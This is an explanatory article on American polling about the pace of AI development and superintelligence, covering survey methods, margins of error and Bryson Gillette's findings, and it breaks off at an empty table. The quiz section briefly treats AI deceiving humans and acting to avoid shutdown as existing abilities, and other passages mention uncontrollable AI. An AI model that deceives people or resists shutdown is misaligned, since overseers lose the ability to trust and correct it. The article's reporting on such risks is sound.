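# Public attitudes to building more capable AI without broad consent

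## What is being built, and what asking the public would mean

Public attitudes to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the views of people outside the industry on how fast companies should develop the technology, how capable they should make it, and who should decide. Pollsters have regularly asked about these views since chatbots like ChatGPT reached a mass audience in late 2022. Most of the polling comes from the United States, so the findings may not hold in other countries. The questions about the most powerful systems date mainly from 2025 and 2026.

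### What the companies say they are building

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) described as a system able to set its own research questions. OpenAI also wants to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", according to TechRadar. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI briefly describes as "a system that can solve human-level problems". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "powerful AI", which City AM's *Anthropic chief* quotes him defining as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Semafor reported that in the same essay he expected AI to soon be "better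 than humans at essentially everything". OpenAI and Meta want systems more capable than any human, according to RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). Developers also hope for large benefits, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

By late 2026, AI systems did expert work in some fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the company's newest models, reports that they solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means they wrote it out so that a computer can check every step. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*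 that models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the code at major AI companies. Agents do much of this work. These are models that carry out a task on a computer over many steps without a person typing each instruction. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

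### Expert-level AI and superintelligence

The companies use their terms loosely, so a pollster who asks about "AGI" cannot know what the respondent has in mind. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, dealt with this by having people read a description first. The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, hosts the results. The survey distinguishes two levels of ability.

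Expert-level AI works on its own and matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Respondents read examples that included running a scientific research project from start to finish, treating patients as well as a specialist doctor, and carrying out a multi-year business plan. They also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Bryson Gillette, like some other pollsters, called it "superhuman AI". Its description gave examples of what such AI could do, such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing still better AI systems, and named only Meta and OpenAI as companies that had said they intended to build it.

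The models of late 2026 do not clearly fit either level. They have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve. But OpenAI found that, on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of its agents' successes over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

Superhuman AI may also arrive soon after expert-level AI. An AI that can do AI research can help build its successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey read that, for this reason, many AI researchers think the step between the two levels could take months or even weeks. Amodei says the process is already beginning across the industry. OpenAI is pursuing it too, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

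### Three things "consent" can mean

Both companies say the public should have some part in this. OpenAI says AGI "must be democratically governed", and Amodei says "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Neither phrase specifies what having a say would involve, and "consent", a term often used in this discussion, has at least three meanings.

The strictest form of consent is informed agreement by each person affected, like the consent a patient gives before an operation. The surgeon explains what will happen and what could go wrong, and the patient decides whether to sign the form. If the patient refuses, the operation doesn't go ahead, and nobody else can sign instead.

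A democratic process can authorise something that some people oppose. When a town votes to raise a tax for a new school, the residents who voted against it pay the tax too. The vote authorises the tax because it followed the rules and could have gone the other way. Elected representatives can also give this kind of authorisation without asking the public directly, and this is the kind OpenAI means when it writes of "informed democratic choices".

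People can also show acceptance by using something. Shoppers who switch from cash to cards never vote on the change, but a shopkeeper can see from the till that they have taken to it. Many people have accepted AI in this way. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, while the share who use it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent.

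A person can give one kind of consent and withhold another. Someone might use a chatbot every morning, vote for a candidate who promises to stop superintelligence, and never have heard anyone explain the risks.

"Broad consent" combines parts of the first two meanings. It is agreement by most of the people affected, given knowingly and through a process that could have ended in refusal. "Public buy-in", the phrase common in campaigns and polls, is a weaker standard, meaning that the public supports development under the conditions on offer. Some campaigners want superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public buy-in. A survey can measure buy-in fairly directly. Its respondents are not deciding anything, so it cannot supply consent, but it is the main evidence of what people would say if asked for it.

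### How an opinion survey works

A pollster interviews about a thousand people and draws conclusions about some 260 million American adults. Whether that is reasonable depends first on how the interviewees got into the sample.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, uses this kind of sample. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how it was drawn for a July 2026 poll. NORC starts from a list covering about 97 percent of American households, picks households at random, and recruits them by post, email, telephone and home visits. Those who join form a standing panel, and each poll draws at random from its members. About 25 percent of the selected households joined the panel, and about 30 percent of the members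 invited to the July poll completed it, for a combined response rate of 7.4 percent. Random selection protects against pollsters choosing convenient people, but not against people choosing not to take part.

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. It is cheaper and faster, and much AI polling relies on it. The Pew Research Center, quoted by PBS, warns of a risk that "these samples will not resemble the larger population". A particular worry for questions about technology is that people who fill in online surveys for small rewards may be more comfortable with computers than other people are. Some surveys are hard to classify. Bryson Gillette says it selected all its respondents at random, but it reached them by text message and through a panel, and choosing at random from an opt-in panel still yields only people who volunteered.

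Two polls can also get different results just because they survey different populations. AP-NORC interviews adults, while Fox News (2026) draws names at random from a national list of registered voters, a narrower group.

Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the sample. The pollster counts each of them as two people and everybody else as 0.89 of a person (80 divided by 90), so that each group has the same share of the results as of the population. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The polling company YouGov, which runs a large opt-in panel, used nearly the same list for CBS News (2026). Weighting corrects only for imbalances in the characteristics on the list, so if the young people who answer are keener on AI than the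 young people who don't, counting them twice makes the result less accurate.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little, through luck. The margin of error is the usual measure of that luck, or of the "wiggle room", as Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

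where n is the number of people interviewed and p is the share giving a certain answer. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent: if the pollster drew the sample again and again, about 95 results in 100 would land within that distance of the truth. With 1,000 interviews and an even split, p is 0.5, and p(1−p)/n is 0.25 divided by 1,000, or 0.00025. Its square root is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031. So the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way, and a result of 50 percent is compatible with anything from about 47 to 53. Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin.

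Published margins are often larger because weighting reduces precision. When a few people count double, any way in which they happen to be unusual counts double too. In the example with the under-30s, 1,000 weighted interviews are about as informative as 900 unweighted ones. Statisticians call the ratio of these two numbers the design effect, here 1.11, and the margin grows with its square root. Real polls weight on many characteristics at once, which reduces precision further. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a probability sample of 1,330 adults, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5.

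Langer Research, a polling firm, warns that many public polls leave out the design effect and so understate their margins of error. The table compares the margin given by the basic formula with the published margin for four surveys. One is *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of likely voters that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran over web panels in June 2026.

| Survey | Interviews | Formula alone | Published margin |
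|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | 1,165 | ±2.9 | ±3.7 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |

Bryson Gillette weighted its sample but published a margin of error that doesn't account for the weighting. If weighting reduced its precision as much as it reduced AP-NORC's, the margin would be nearer 2.8 points. The difference hardly matters unless a result is close, when it could.

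Margins of error are also wider for smaller groups. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was 5.4 points for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents, so a gap of a few points between the parties may be due to chance. A difference between two polls may be too, because both have sampling error. If each poll has a margin of 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points.

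All of this covers only the error that comes from chance in who gets sampled. Election polls show how much other error there can be, because they can be checked against the results. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls with the results and found that about 23 percent missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with an expected 5 percent. Some of that error comes from voters who decide late and from guesses about who will turn out. A survey of all adults about AI doesn't have those problems, but it also has no official result that would show how far off it was.

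### The form of the question

A forced choice makes the respondent pick between two stated options. In September 2025 AP-NORC (2025) asked whether things in the country were heading in the right or the wrong direction, reversing the order of the options for half the sample in case people favoured whichever came first. Almost everyone chose one, with 75 percent saying wrong and 24 percent right. Later that month The Economist/YouGov (2025) asked a very similar question with "not sure" as a third option, and 7 percent took it. Fifty-nine percent said "wrong track" and 34 percent said right direction. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's "wrong track" share to only 63 percent, so the extra option cannot account for the whole gap between the polls. Their samples, wording and dates also differed.

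The "not sure" option may matter more in questions about AI, since many people have little basis for an opinion. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked one question with answers ranging from very positive to very negative, 23 percent of people who don't use AI chose "not sure", compared with 5 percent of heavy users. Without that option, some of the 23 percent would presumably have picked another answer. Survey researchers use the term "nonattitude" for an answer made up on the spot by someone who had no view before being asked.

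Agree/disagree items overstate support for whichever position the pollster wrote down, because some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit known as acquiescence. A few of the people who agree that "AI companies should slow down" would also agree that AI companies should press ahead.

### The puzzle

AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI avoids the agree/disagree problem because it offers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" as answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 percent of a probability sample of 2,140 American adults, surveyed in late September 2026, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slow. The published margin of error is 2.9 points, so allowing for sampling error, the true share saying "too fast" could plausibly be as low as about 61 percent. On superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette classed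 the same share, 64 percent, as "not bought in", meaning that they wanted it never built, or built only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

Companies are still building more capable AI, although most Americans say they have doubts about where the technology is going. OpenAI is working towards its automated researcher by March 2028. Amodei (2026) is among the company leaders calling for a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

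## How fast people want AI development to go

In 2026, at least four pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI, and in each poll a majority, ranging from 59 to 71 percent, said it was too fast. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in whom the pollsters interviewed and whether they let people say they weren't sure.

In a January Fox News poll of registered voters, 59 percent thought AI was moving too quickly, 33 percent thought the pace was right and 6 percent thought it was too slow (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). In February, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults and included "not sure" among the answers. In that survey, 63 percent said "too quickly" and only 2 percent said "too slowly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

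The Economist and YouGov asked about the pace of AI in two of their regular polls. From May 9 to 11, 71 percent of respondents said it was moving too fast when asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" From May 29 to June 1, 65 percent said "too quickly" when asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" In September, AP-NORC asked specifically about AI development in the United States, and 64 percent said it was moving too fast, while 27 percent said the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

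| Poll (2026) | Interviews | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | 59 | 33 | 6 | – |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71 | 27 | 2 | Not offered |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
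| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |

Very few people want AI development to go faster, though AP-NORC found several times as many who do as Pew and YouGov did. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because margins of error are smaller for shares close to zero, and AP-NORC's is about 1.6 points for an answer that 8 percent of people give. The wording may have contributed. A question about development "in the U.S." could remind some people of competition with other countries, and people who fear America is falling behind might well answer "too slow".

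### The "not sure" option and the two May polls

Between two polls taken about three weeks apart in May, the share of Americans saying AI development is going "too fast" fell from 71 to 65 percent. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 5 points. The drop is larger than that, so at first sight some Americans seem to have changed their minds.

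The answer options were different, however. In the first poll people could choose only "too fast", "the right pace" or "too slowly", and those three answers add up to 100 percent. The second poll also offered "don't know". Twelve percent took it, which left 88 percent for the other three. To compare like with like, one can drop the people who didn't know and work out the share among those who took a position:

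65 ÷ 88 = 0.739, or about 74 percent

On this basis the share saying "too fast" went up by three points, which is within the margin of error.

That calculation assumes that the undecided 12 percent, if YouGov had pressed them, would have split in the same proportions as everyone else. If all of them had said "too quickly", the second figure would have been 77 percent, and if none had, it would have stayed at 65. The true change on a like-for-like question could therefore be anything from a fall of six points to a rise of six, before allowing for sampling error. The two polls would have matched exactly, at 71, 27 and 2 percent, if 6 of the 12 points had gone to "too quickly", 5 to "about the right pace" and 1 to "too slowly".

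So the two polls give no good evidence that opinion moved in either direction. The questions also differed a little, and YouGov describes the earlier one only as "similar" in its write-up of the second poll.

The same problem affects comparisons between pollsters. In Pew's February poll, 63 percent said "too quickly," and in AP-NORC's September poll, 64 percent did. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, and excluding them raises Pew's figure to 75 percent (63 ÷ 84). Nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked one of the three speeds, so the same calculation raises its figure only to 65 percent. The share was therefore flat between February and September if respondents who didn't pick a speed are counted, but fell by ten points if they are excluded.

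People with no firm view may tend to pick the middle answer when they have to choose. In the two polls that recorded a sizeable "not sure" group, 19 and 22 percent said the pace was about right. In the other three, the figures were 27, 27 and 33 percent. The polls differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove the explanation. A pollster could test it by asking everyone the same question on the same day and offering "not sure" to a random half of them.

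None of this changes the basic finding. Pew's 63 percent is a share of all respondents, including the unsure, so it would still be a majority even if every undecided person were happy with the pace.

### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans differed more in AP-NORC's poll than in YouGov's. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In early May, YouGov found that 77 percent of Democrats, 68 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of independents thought so. In the late May poll, the figures were 71 percent for Democrats, 66 percent for Republicans and 59 percent for independents.

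Democrats gave much the same answer all three times, while the Republican figure in September was at least 12 points lower than in May. Some Republicans may have followed President Trump's lead. Fortune reports that by the time of AP-NORC's poll, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump had pushed back because he feared that China would gain an advantage. But the two pollsters also draw their samples and word the question differently, and either difference could produce a gap. A second AP-NORC poll with the same question would help to separate these explanations.

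Although 54 percent of Republicans polled said AI is developing too fast, the true share could be slightly less than half. The margin of error for Republicans alone was probably about 5 points, judging by AP-NORC's smaller July poll.

Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the September poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 67 percent disapproved.

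The evidence on age is contradictory. In YouGov's early May poll, older people were the most likely to say AI was moving too fast, with 79 percent of those aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 64 percent of adults under 30. A third of the under-30s thought the pace was about right, more than in any other age group. In the late May poll, 28 percent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. But Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older.

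Younger adults may have changed their minds over the summer. Gallup (2026) found in its annual survey with Bentley University that Americans had become less positive about AI, especially the young. But young people already had mixed feelings before the summer. In Pew's February survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. In May, 60 percent of under-30s told YouGov they were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on. Yet 45 percent of under-30s thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would create economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of people aged 45 and over. Someone who expects both large losses and large gains could give either answer about pace, and small differences between polls might change which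 one they give.

### Slowing down or stopping

People who say AI development is going "too fast" might want a six-month delay, or they might want to close the AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on a September 2026 poll, separates the two positions. Its main finding is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring, which may be part of why they didn't want development to end.

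AP-NORC's respondents gave some idea of what they would want a slower pace to achieve. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half rated promoting technological innovation that highly. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three.

Slightly fewer than half of respondents rated competing with China as very important, even though they could give every goal that rating. Competition with China is a common argument against slowing down, and the one Trump gives. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate it as very important and to stress economic growth, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

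Two other pollsters did make people choose between speed and caution. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent preferred fast development and earlier breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. The result was consistent across generations (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

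These figures are much higher than the 59 percent of voters who told Fox News a month later that AI was moving too quickly. The two-way choice had no middle option, so voters who were content with the current pace had to choose one or the other. If everyone who said "too quickly" in January would have chosen caution in December, roughly half of the other voters (21 of 41 percentage points) would have chosen it too. For those people, "careful" can't have meant "slower than now". They may have thought that companies were already careful enough, or could take more care without losing time. The cautious option was also hard to reject because it was worded as getting something right the first time.

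The 8 in 10 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people want AI to slow down. It is better evidence that the prospect of China getting ahead does not persuade most voters to prefer speed over caution.

In the late May poll, The Economist/YouGov also asked whether AI could currently think and reason better or worse than humans. Forty-three percent said worse, 21 percent about the same and 17 percent better, while 19 percent didn't know. In the same sample, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. Since only 38 percent rated AI as equal to or better than humans, at least about 27 percent of the sample must have thought it was advancing too quickly without believing that it could already match a person.

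Across age groups, a higher opinion of AI's abilities doesn't seem to go with a stronger wish to slow it down. YouGov found that 48 percent of adults under 45 thought AI reasoned at least as well as humans, compared with 31 percent of older adults. The younger group was also more relaxed about the pace of development. Within each group, though, the people most impressed by AI could still be the most worried about its speed.

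Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People surprised by the pace have one more reason to call it too fast, though surprise doesn't necessarily mean disapproval.

### Change since 2023

Americans have leaned towards slower AI development since pollsters began asking about it in the chatbot era. In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) described a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which a majority of adults wanted to slow AI down.

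In January 2024 the polling firm Verasight had people read an argument that faster AI development would improve lives and make economies richer, and another that the technology posed safety risks. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47 percent favoured slowing down, 24 percent favoured speeding up and 29 percent favoured neither. Of the whole sample, 24 percent were fully in favour of slowing down and 10 percent were fully in favour of speeding up. Verasight gives the number of interviews as 1,000 in one place and 3,000 in another; its 3.5-point margin of error fits the smaller number better.

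In all three polls, people who want slower or more careful AI development far outnumber those who want speed, but we can't tell from these polls whether the gap has grown. The share wanting slower or more careful development was 47 percent in January 2024, 77 percent in May 2025 and about 80 percent in December 2025. However, only the first poll, by Verasight, let people take neither side. Excluding the 29 percent who did so raises Verasight's figure to 66 percent (47 ÷ 71), which removes more than half of the apparent rise to 77. The polls also gave respondents different arguments to read.

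Questions that the same pollster has repeated give better evidence of change, but in these polls they concern people's general feelings about AI, its effects and its regulation, rather than its pace. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has repeated several questions about harm and regulation. The table gives the share of respondents in each case.

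| Answer | Pollster | Earlier (%) | Later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 50 (June 2025) | 52 (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac University Poll | 54 (April 2025) | 64 (March 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69 (April 2025) | 74 (March 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | Pew | 62 (2024) | 67 (February 2026) |
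| Confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly | Fox News | 39 (2023) | 36 (January 2026) |
| AI's effects on the economy will be mostly or entirely negative | The Economist/YouGov | 45 (February 2026) | 41 (May 29–June 1, 2026) |

The largest change is in Quinnipiac's question on education. Some of it comes from people making up their minds, since the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 15 to 9 percent. But opinion also became more pessimistic, with the share expecting more harm than good rising from 63 to 70 percent among those who took a side.

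Other changes are too small to mean much. The share of people in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited rose by two points, but the 2026 survey alone had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The three-point difference between the two Fox News polls, both of ordinary size, could easily be due to chance, though Draeger takes it as a sign that Americans increasingly doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew's similar question supports that reading better, because a five-point rise in a survey of more than 5,000 people would be unlikely to be due to chance if the 2024 sample was of similar size.

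The apparent drop in pessimism on YouGov's question about the economy during the spring of 2026 also came from more people being unsure. Their share of the sample rose from about 14 percent to 20 percent. Among everyone else, the share expecting mostly negative effects barely changed, from 52 percent in February to 51 percent at the start of June.

In Gallup's surveys, attitudes improved for two years before declining in 2026, so opinion hasn't worsened steadily since 2023. Most of the other repeated questions suggest the public became somewhat more negative between 2025 and 2026. Questions about regulation and education are among the clearer examples.

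Many people who think AI is moving too fast are not pessimistic about it, so changes in pessimism and changes in support for slowing AI down should be considered separately. In Pew's February survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 40 percent expected its effect on society to be negative. Even if all of that 40 percent also said "too quickly", another 23 percent of adults wanted a slower pace without expecting AI to be bad for society overall. In YouGov's early May poll, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast and 51 percent were pessimistic about its long-term impact, so at least 20 percent held the first view without the second.

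## What people say about superintelligence itself

People who want AI development to slow down may want superintelligence eventually or not at all, and questions about pace can't separate the two groups. Bryson Gillette's survey, which ran from September 29 to October 5, 2025, is the most thorough attempt to separate them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the results, so it matters what respondents read beforehand and which answers they could choose.

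### What respondents read

Respondents read six examples of what superhuman AI (the firm's term for superintelligence) could do. Four sound appealing: making scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, inventing new technologies, solving mathematical and philosophical problems that people have struggled with for centuries, and coordinating global shipping better than human-led institutions do. The other two, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI, sound more threatening. The description ended with the controversy over whether to build superhuman AI, in which proponents argue for "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks".

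The text respondents read was balanced on the whole. The most slanted part was the statement that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. The text left out that other researchers expect a slower transition. This omission matters because a very fast transition would leave little time to correct mistakes. But the statement doesn't seem to have persuaded many respondents, since few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

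### Hopes and fears

Respondents rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six risks as reasons not to. A majority considered each of the twelve a good reason. Sixty-seven percent said this of solving all major scientific challenges, and 66 percent of creating abundance and eliminating scarcity. The least popular benefit, expanding human capabilities and consciousness, got 53 percent. Among the risks, the potential extinction of humanity and AI becoming impossible to control each got 66 percent.

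Many people must have accepted reasons both for and against building superhuman AI. If 67 percent accept the scientific case for it and 66 percent accept extinction as a reason against it, at least 33 percent accept both (67 + 66 − 100).

These ratings show which considerations people accept, but not how much each one matters to them. Some are also hard to interpret. For example, 23% said human extinction was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Few can have meant that extinction wouldn't matter, but they may have thought it too unlikely to count, or been confused by being asked to call a terrible outcome a "good" reason.

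Bryson Gillette concludes that Americans are less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI than about those of expert-level AI, but the gap may have more to do with the choice of benefits than with the level of AI. The two lists contained mostly different benefits. Curing diseases, on the expert-level list, got 83 percent, while "ending disease, aging, and death", on the superhuman list, got 58 percent. Some people who want cancer cured may not want to abolish death. Competing with other countries was on both lists, and got 60 percent for expert-level AI and 59 percent for superhuman AI.

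### Whether to build it

The survey also asked how companies should develop each kind of AI, if at all. The table combines Bryson Gillette's figures with the more detailed split in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Three of the numbers (34, 12 and 11) come from subtracting one published figure from another, so rounding could put them off by a point.

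| Position | Expert-level AI (%) | Superhuman AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 40 | 34 |
| "Ambiguous" | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12 | 11 |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5 | 5 |

Bryson Gillette calls people in the top two rows "not bought in" to development under current conditions, people in the bottom two "bought in", and the rest "ambiguous". For superhuman AI, 64 percent were not bought in, 16 percent were ambiguous and 16 percent were bought in. For expert-level AI, the figures were 57 percent (56 in one of the firm's tables), 22 percent and 17 percent. The firm's executive summary says just under 1 in 10 were bought in to expert-level AI, which contradicts its own tables.

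Thirty percent of Americans said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and another 34 percent would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe. These groups make up 64 percent of Americans, but only the first opposes superintelligence whatever the circumstances. About half of adults would accept it under some conditions, counting the 34 percent and the 16 percent who were in favor.

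The condition is demanding, though. The Future of Life Institute describes it as scientific agreement that superhuman AI is safe and controllable. If scientists never reach that agreement, the 34 percent would oppose development indefinitely, like the people who said "never". A developer's word probably wouldn't be enough for many of them either. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the companies developing it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Putting control first is popular in other polls too. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82 percent of likely voters backed a version of it.

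The share who were bought in was nearly the same for expert-level and superhuman AI. The share saying "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI, while the conditional and ambiguous groups were each 6 points smaller. Some people distinguish between the two levels. Of those who were not bought in to superhuman AI, 18 percent (about 12 percent of all adults) were ambiguous about expert-level AI or bought in to it.

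### Who is in each group

People who did not support superhuman AI tended to be older (45 percent were 55 or over), and 55 percent were women. Their education and political views were similar to those of adults in general. More than half said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, and 27 percent had never used an AI tool.

Two-thirds of the bought-in group were men, and 39 percent were under 35. Twenty-two percent worked in tech, and 42 percent used AI every day. The group leaned Republican (47 percent) and thought technology companies should decide how to develop advanced AI. The ambiguous group was also mostly male, at 59 percent, but it leaned Democratic (44 percent) and preferred to leave the decision to national regulators. Each of these two groups had only about 320 people, so the margin of error for their political leanings is at least 5 points.

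The groups for expert-level AI looked similar. Among those who were not bought in, 56 percent were women and 30 percent had never used AI. Among those who were bought in, 64 percent were men and 40 percent used AI daily. People who were ambiguous about expert-level AI were younger than average and used AI about as much as adults overall.

### Two results of 64 percent

In the same survey, 64 percent of adults supported an "immediate pause" on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute. That question covered advanced AI in general, while the 64 percent who did not favor superhuman AI were answering a separate question about superhuman AI alone.

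The format also differed, because respondents judged several policies one at a time and could support as many as they liked. Seventy-three percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both (73 + 64 − 100). Those answers can be consistent, since someone could want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But some who supported the pause may have preferred another policy.

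The two groups also may not be the same people, since anywhere from 28 to 64 percent of adults could belong to both. The headline "64 percent of Americans want to ban superintelligence" would be wrong on either reading.

### What people know about AI

Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge by listing 16 abilities and asking whether AI already had each one or when it might. It classed the 24 percent who got at least 12 right as high-knowledge, the 15 percent who got 7 or fewer right as low-knowledge, and everyone else as in between.

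| | High (%) | Moderate (%) | Low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought in to superhuman AI | 72 | 64 | 49 |
| Bought in to superhuman AI | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| Good reason not to build: potential human extinction | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| Good reason not to build: AI impossible to control | 77 | 66 | 52 |
| Good reason to build: solving major scientific challenges | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| Good reason to build: creating abundance | 71 | 67 | 54 |
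| Good reason to build: ending disease, ageing and death | 55 | 60 | 55 |

People who scored well were much warier of superhuman AI. The 23-point gap between high and low scorers is too large to be due to chance, even with only about 300 low scorers. This is some evidence against the idea that people doubt superintelligence because they don't understand AI.

Careless answering may explain part of the pattern, since someone clicking at random would score low on the quiz and give lukewarm ratings to everything that followed. But random clicking should lower the ratings of benefits and risks about equally. High and low scorers differed by 16 to 31 points on the six risks, and by no more than 17 points on any of the six benefits.

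The quiz's content is a bigger problem. Its list of abilities included deceiving humans and acting to avoid shutdown, and the correct answer was that AI could already do both. Fewer than half of respondents got either one right. People who had followed alarming news about AI would have found these questions easier, so the score partly measures exposure to such news. Age could matter too, since 47 percent of high scorers were 55 or older, and older people were less likely to be bought in. A fairer test would compare people of the same age and leave out the questions about dangerous behaviour.

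Self-rated knowledge relates to people's views differently than quiz scores do. In the group that supported superhuman AI, 36 percent claimed advanced or expert knowledge, a larger share than among adults overall. Among high scorers on the quiz, 80 percent described their knowledge as basic or working. Self-described experts resembled low scorers in their support for unrestricted development of AI, at 46 percent and 39 percent. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52 percent supported it. Some of these workers have expertise that a short quiz wouldn't detect, but many also have careers that depend on the technology.

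### Is it wrong to create AI?

Another survey from the same month seems to show a much more relaxed public. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison between October 7 and 16, 2025. Respondents said how far they agreed with several moral statements about AI. The table combines the three degrees of agreement into one figure and does the same for disagreement.

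| Statement | Agree (%) | Neither (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
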